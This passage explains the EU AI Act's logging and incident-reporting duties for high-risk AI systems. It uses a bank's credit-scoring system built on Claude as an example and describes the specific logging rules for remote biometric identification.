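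The duty applies to the high-risk system, which is often not the AI company's own product. If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on Claude, the bank has to make sure the system keeps logs. It could store them on its own servers and meet the duty even if Anthropic retained nothing. Like EFS and PSP, the Act thus puts the main burden of logging on the AI company's customer, but it requires the logs to be kept about six times as long.

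The log that the EU AI Act requires may contain much less than a transcript. For most high-risk systems, the Act does not specify exactly what to record. A credit-scoring log might need the time, the model version, the result and the person who reviewed it, but not every word of an applicant's letter. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, for which logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. These logs can show whether police misused a face search, but they also create a record of the people it matched.

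Article 55 separately requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. It does not require them to store every prompt, but a company that retains no customer text will depend heavily on automated alerts and customer reports to learn of incidents. For high-risk systems, the Act also requires organisations that discover a serious incident to inform the system's provider immediately. In the credit-scoring example, that provider could be the bank itself, so the report might never reach Anthropic.
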